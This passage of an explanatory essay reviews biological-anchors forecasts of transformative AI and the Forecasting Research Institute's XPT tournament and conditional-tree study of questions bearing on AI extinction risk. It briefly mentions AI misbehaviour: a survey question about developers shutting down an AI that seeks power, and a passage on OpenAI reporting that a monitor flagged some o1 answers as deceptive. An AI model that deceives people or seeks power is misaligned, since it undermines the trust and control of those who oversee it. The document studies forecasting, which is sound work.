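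McCaslin's evidence bears on his distrust of the anchors. If very different brains gave about the same intelligence per neuron, the amount of hardware would be informative even to someone who did not know what design AI would use. Her survey offers slight support for that similarity. But later work suggests that ravens may match chimpanzees with about a sixth of the cortical neurons, so design may make a several-fold difference even among vertebrates. The animal data do not limit how large the difference could be for a machine.

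Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the method, setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. The post accepts most of the criticisms its author had heard but argues that the anchors can still do this. For this purpose the evolution anchor is especially important, because it is the natural upper limit. Cotra obtained it by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the combined computation of 10²¹ creatures with nervous systems like a nematode worm's.

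Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that the evolution anchor counts the animals' neurons but not their environment. Repeating evolution on a computer would mean simulating the environment too, which might add many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to the computation required. Cotra expected environments to need much less computation than the agents in them, at least for training AI. That is plausible for a large model but less so for a worm, whose nervous system needs very little computation. The evolution anchor is therefore a less secure upper limit than it looks, though engineers may well find shortcuts that evolution lacked.

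### What went wrong with the date

By 2026 a median in the 2050s looked much too late. Alexander argued that the structure of Cotra's model had still held up well, because AI had improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms. He saw no paradigm shift of the kind he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. Models that use extra computation while answering arrived around 2024, but he judged this too small a change to count. That judgment is debatable, because these models let developers increase capability in a way that a measure of training computation does not capture. Alexander gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting an earlier date.

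Alexander also thought the stranger anchors had done little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. But this agreement does not show that the medium-horizon anchor is right, and that anchor still depends on the comparison with a human brain.

He mostly blamed the estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra expected slower progress towards a transformative model and assumed a gain of roughly 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Epoch later estimated 3.0 times a year for frontier AI.

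Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and that it grew by a factor of 10.7. The 3.6 appears to be a mistake, because elsewhere in the same article it is Epoch's measured growth in physical compute alone, which gives about 10.7 when multiplied by 3.0 for algorithms. John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which Alexander drew on, puts the model's original growth rate at about 2.5 and the measured rate at about 12. Cotra's own trends for the years after 2025 multiply to between 2.4 and 2.6. The forecasting error was therefore larger than Alexander reported.

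### How much a brain comparison moves the date

Each error's effect on the date is easy to calculate. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, covering a gap of size G takes log G ÷ log g years. Alexander puts the total gap at twelve orders of magnitude, which would run from the 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to 10³⁵ FLOP, a little above Cotra's medium-horizon median.

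| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Effect of a twofold error | Effect of a fourfold error | Gap between short and long horizon medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (original model, report card) | 30.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 17.6 |
| 3.6 (assumed, Alexander) | 21.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 12.6 |
| 10.7 (measured, Alexander) | 11.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| 12 (measured, report card) | 11.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.5 |

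Replacing the assumed growth rate with the measured one brings the date forward by about ten years using Alexander's figures, and by nineteen using the report card's. The 2.5 row also ends in 2050, very near Cotra's median. This match is partly luck, because she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later.

Suppose a study like McCaslin's was wrong by a factor of two about how much ability a brain gets from each neuron, and a forecaster carried the error over into the required computation. The forecast date would move by about half a year or less at either of Alexander's growth rates. The effect is larger in Cotra's neural network anchors, because a bigger model also needs more training data. By her account, a tenfold increase in model size requires about a hundredfold increase in training computation, so a twofold error in size becomes a roughly fourfold error in computation.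 That would still move the date by only about seven months to a year and a half. Cotra's uncertainty about the size of a transformative model relative to the brain was about a thousandfold in each direction.

More precise brain comparisons would thus have improved the 2020 forecast little. A mistake about whether the brain is the right yardstick could matter far more, because the error would not be limited to a factor of two. The report card gives some idea of the scale. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034. Most of the remaining change, to around 2030, came from cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That cut was based on an estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate, not on evidence from brains.

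Comparisons between animals may be more useful for judging how quickly ability rises with computation. Davidson estimated how much more computation AI would need to go from automating 20% of economic tasks to automating all of them, and one of his seven considerations was how animal behaviour changes with brain size. His central estimate was four orders of magnitude, which would take about four years if computation grew 10.7-fold a year. Eight orders of magnitude would take about eight years. McCaslin's comparison of large and small brains within each group is relevant, but the effect of size it found came almost entirely from tool use, which is too narrow a basis for such an estimate.

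## Expert disagreement and informative questions: McCaslin's work at FRI

Forecasts based on biological anchors depend on judgements that brain measurements cannot settle, such as how fast algorithms will improve and how much harm capable AI might do. At FRI, McCaslin studied how people make such judgements. She and ten others co-wrote the 2023 report on the XPT, which found that experts and skilled forecasters disagreed widely about the risk from AI. *Conditional Trees* was an attempt to find out what would change their minds.

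### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on threats to humanity, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally saw the arguments of another mixed team.

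Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what others would forecast, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups differed most over AI, with a median extinction forecast of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

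Neither side moved much during four months of discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by five of the original authors, not including McCaslin, suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because feedback on such distant questions would not soon prove them wrong. The format may also have contributed. In comments on FRI's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

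By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended current trends. FRI also found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so these results do not show which group is right about extinction.

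In July 2023, FRI and Rose Hadshar compared XPT forecasts with some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar then gave her own view of which were more plausible, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. She noted that the XPT had no forecasts of the 2020 training requirement, a very important input. The tournament could therefore help check Cotra's growth rates, but not her use of the brain as a yardstick.

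### From interviews to 75 questions

The participants most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators, so learning the outcomes would do little to show which side was right. Experts had commented on the XPT's questions before the tournament, but nobody had worked out which questions were the most informative.

A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how much each would change the probability of a final outcome. In this study, the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. McCaslin conducted 11 of the interviews, Josh Rosenberg 10 and Ezra Karger three.

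The interviewer first asked for the interviewee's current probability of extinction. The interviewee then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise that probability a lot, picked the best one, and gave a new probability of extinction if it happened. They repeated this for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. People who expected AI to advance quickly could choose earlier dates, and those who already thought extinction likely could name reassuring events instead. There was a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

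The experts, whom FRI found through its funders and contacts, were more worried than those in the XPT. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. FRI included the three superforecasters partly to balance the experts.

A team that included McCaslin then turned the interviewees' ideas into questions with definite answers. This could change the meaning considerably. One expert had proposed that it would be physically possible to create an extinction-level virus and that small groups would have the technology. The finished question was about what a panel of specialists would believe by 2030. For the answer to be yes, at least 60% would have to agree that such a pathogen was already possible or probably would be within 70 years, and at least 30% that someone could probably make it for under $5 million in that time. The panel's opinion is much easier to check than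 the original idea, but it could be wrong.

The count of 75 questions includes 15 that the appendix marks as not completed. Some of these were too similar to others, and the team did not finish writing the rest.

### Measuring the value of information

An event is a poor indicator if it would change nobody's mind, or if it is almost certain not to happen. Value of information (VOI) accounts for both problems by measuring how much the answer to a question is expected to change a forecaster's belief about the final outcome.

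Let p be the forecaster's current probability of extinction, and q the probability after learning the answer. McCaslin and colleagues measure the change with a standard quantity from statistics, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

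VOI = P(yes) × D(q if yes, p) + P(no) × D(q if no, p)

Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so their VOI must be low. To compare people fairly, the researchers divide it by the most that person could learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether extinction will happen:

maximum VOI = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 17% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. If the event happened, the forecaster would multiply the risk by 1.9, to 32.3%. The 17% and the 1.9 are the experts' averages for a question about AI systems locking people out of parts of normal life, while the 20% is only for illustration.

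1. The two possible new beliefs must average out at 17%. If the event does not happen, the risk therefore falls to (17% − 20% × 32.3%) ÷ 80% = 13.2%.
2. The change after a yes is D(32.3%, 17%) = 0.0694, and after a no it is D(13.2%, 17%) = 0.0055.
3. The VOI is 0.2 × 0.0694 + 0.8 × 0.0055 = 0.0183.
4. The maximum for someone starting at 17% is 0.456, so the question achieves 0.0183 ÷ 0.456, or about 4% of it.

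The forecaster would expect the answer to remove about 4% of their uncertainty about extinction. The experts' actual score for this question was lower, at 1.26%, because the researchers calculated a score for each person before averaging, which can give a very different result from putting the group's average answers into the formula.

### What the raters found informative

Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five people who knew the worried experts' views well rated questions in the experts' place. The researchers used these quick ratings to choose 11 interview questions, and added two popular ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, while eleven experts rated smaller random selections. In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters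 rated another eight popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site, and two interview questions that had not passed the first round.

The table shows average scores for selected questions as a percentage of the maximum VOI. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human-level abilities.

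| Event and deadline | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | Interview | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
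| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power (2050) | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Specialists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (2030) | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending, difficult alignment and little political attention (2070) | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment for superintelligence (2027) | Popular | 0.28% | not asked |
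| AI matches graduate students in a two-hour exam (2040) | Popular | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, according to the superforecasters' ratings (p = .025). Those resolving later were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

Superforecasters tended to favour events in which AI does visible harm, while experts gave their highest score to the absence of any aligned AGI by 2070. That outcome would raise the experts' estimates of extinction by half on average, but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that AGI of any kind had probably not arrived. If so, the two groups disagree about what the outcome would mean, and seeing it happen could widen their disagreement about extinction.

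Seven superforecasters also completed a full tree, giving probabilities for all 16 combinations of four high-scoring events. On average, they would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as they did at the time if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as likely if none did.

The links in a tree need not be causal, which affects how a policymaker should read them. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, was surprised that a serious AI incident would make experts so much more worried, because it might also prompt governments and companies to act. The incident would still be evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, even if the reaction made the world safer.

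### How much the ninefold result depends on

The result depends on the judgement of eight people, whose average estimate of the risk was only 0.25%. They had just spent a long FRI project debating the subject with worried experts. McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn readers not to give them much weight. Three features of the comparison suggest the true advantage of interviews is smaller than ninefold.

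A single answer can change the averages considerably. One superforecaster's answers gave the question about people being locked out of normal life 25% of the maximum score. This person thought the event had only a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of their total probability of extinction came from scenarios in which it happened. The other seven raters averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. The near-term advantage is about ten to one in the published averages, which are rounded, and between six and seven to one without this superforecaster's answer.

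The effect is larger for the later questions. The question about a million deaths also scored high because of one person's answer, and it was one of the two that had not passed the first round. That round ranked questions by the median of the superforecasters' ratings, which one extreme answer hardly changes, while the final ranking used the mean. Without this question, the elevenfold advantage drops to less than fivefold. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but a sample of eight people is too small to show whether it does.

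A bigger problem is that most of the interview questions had been screened for informativeness, while the popular questions were just the ones with the most users. The popular questions included whether AI could make a good film and whether a language model could beat a top chess player, and both scored 0.00%. People may enjoy forecasting these without thinking they have any bearing on extinction. The researchers also drew two interview questions at random from those that both groups had placed in the bottom half, which give some idea of what screening contributed. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, while the popular questions averaged about 0.12%. Interviews may well produce better questions at the top end, but a fair test would apply the same screening to the 265 questions the researchers collected from forecasting platforms.

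The same superforecasters did the screening, but they are unlikely to have favoured their earlier choices. Only two questions were chosen because the superforecasters had rated them highest, and several others came from the experts' stand-ins. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick ratings had almost no correlation with their careful ones (0.03). All of them gave the deep learning revenue question zero in the first round, yet it later came second among the 2030 questions. Such shifts also cast doubt on how stable any of the ratings are.

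The experts' ratings give less support to the method. The experts rated only two of the popular questions, and one of those, about AI matching graduate students in an exam, scored higher than nine of the eleven interview questions they saw. They also found the later questions much more informative than those for 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63%, so the questions that could give an early warning were less useful. The stand-ins had predicted the experts' preferences poorly. One of the two randomly chosen questions, about AI buying goods without human involvement, came second among the experts' 2030 questions, so the screening may have removed others that they would have valued.

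There is better evidence that the interviews produced questions on new subjects. Questions about alignment made up 20% of the interview set and 12% of the platform set, and questions about harm from AI made up 20% and 7%. McCaslin compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with existing questions and judged that platforms had wholly or mostly covered two, partly covered 12, and mostly or entirely missed 17. These are one person's ratings, and she had conducted almost half the interviews, but the difference is large enough that a second rater would probably find it too.

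The method is resource-intensive. For most purposes, McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two finished questions each, possibly with language models doing some of the work.

### Whether any of the questions have resolved

The deep learning revenue question is still open. It resolves positively if at least one of four named market research firms reports that revenue at least doubled over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030. The superforecasters in the study gave this a 33% chance and the experts 17%. Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) had a forecast of 40% in August 2025, from 29 forecasters. Manifold's market of the same name was at 25% in April 2025, with very little trading.

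A question about deceptive AI may already have been answered. The expert who proposed it had in mind a system in actual use that did something bad or deceptive, and a later analysis showing that this was not a mistake. The finished question can be met by any of three conditions, one of which requires only that a leading company publicly report deceptive behaviour by its own state-of-the-art system. OpenAI arguably met that condition in 2024, when it reported that a monitor had flagged a small share of its o1 model's answers as deceptive. The superforecasters had expected a positive answer to roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk. A routine test result seems unlikely to have that effect, so the final wording seems to have left out what made the original idea informative.

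Another question, which did not reach the stage of careful rating, depends on Cotra's model. It resolves positively if the largest training run by the end of 2030 uses at least 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a panel of experts would change her assumption about algorithmic progress by no more than 25%. Algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed, so the second condition will probably fail. Interviewees usually named events that would increase the risk, so a negative resolution might be wrongly reassuring.

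McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as they predicted. Some have already changed their minds for other reasons. Between July 2023 and the first half of 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 1% to 4.2% and another's from 0.1% to 0.4%. On average, the superforecasters had expected only two of the events they rated to have an effect that large.
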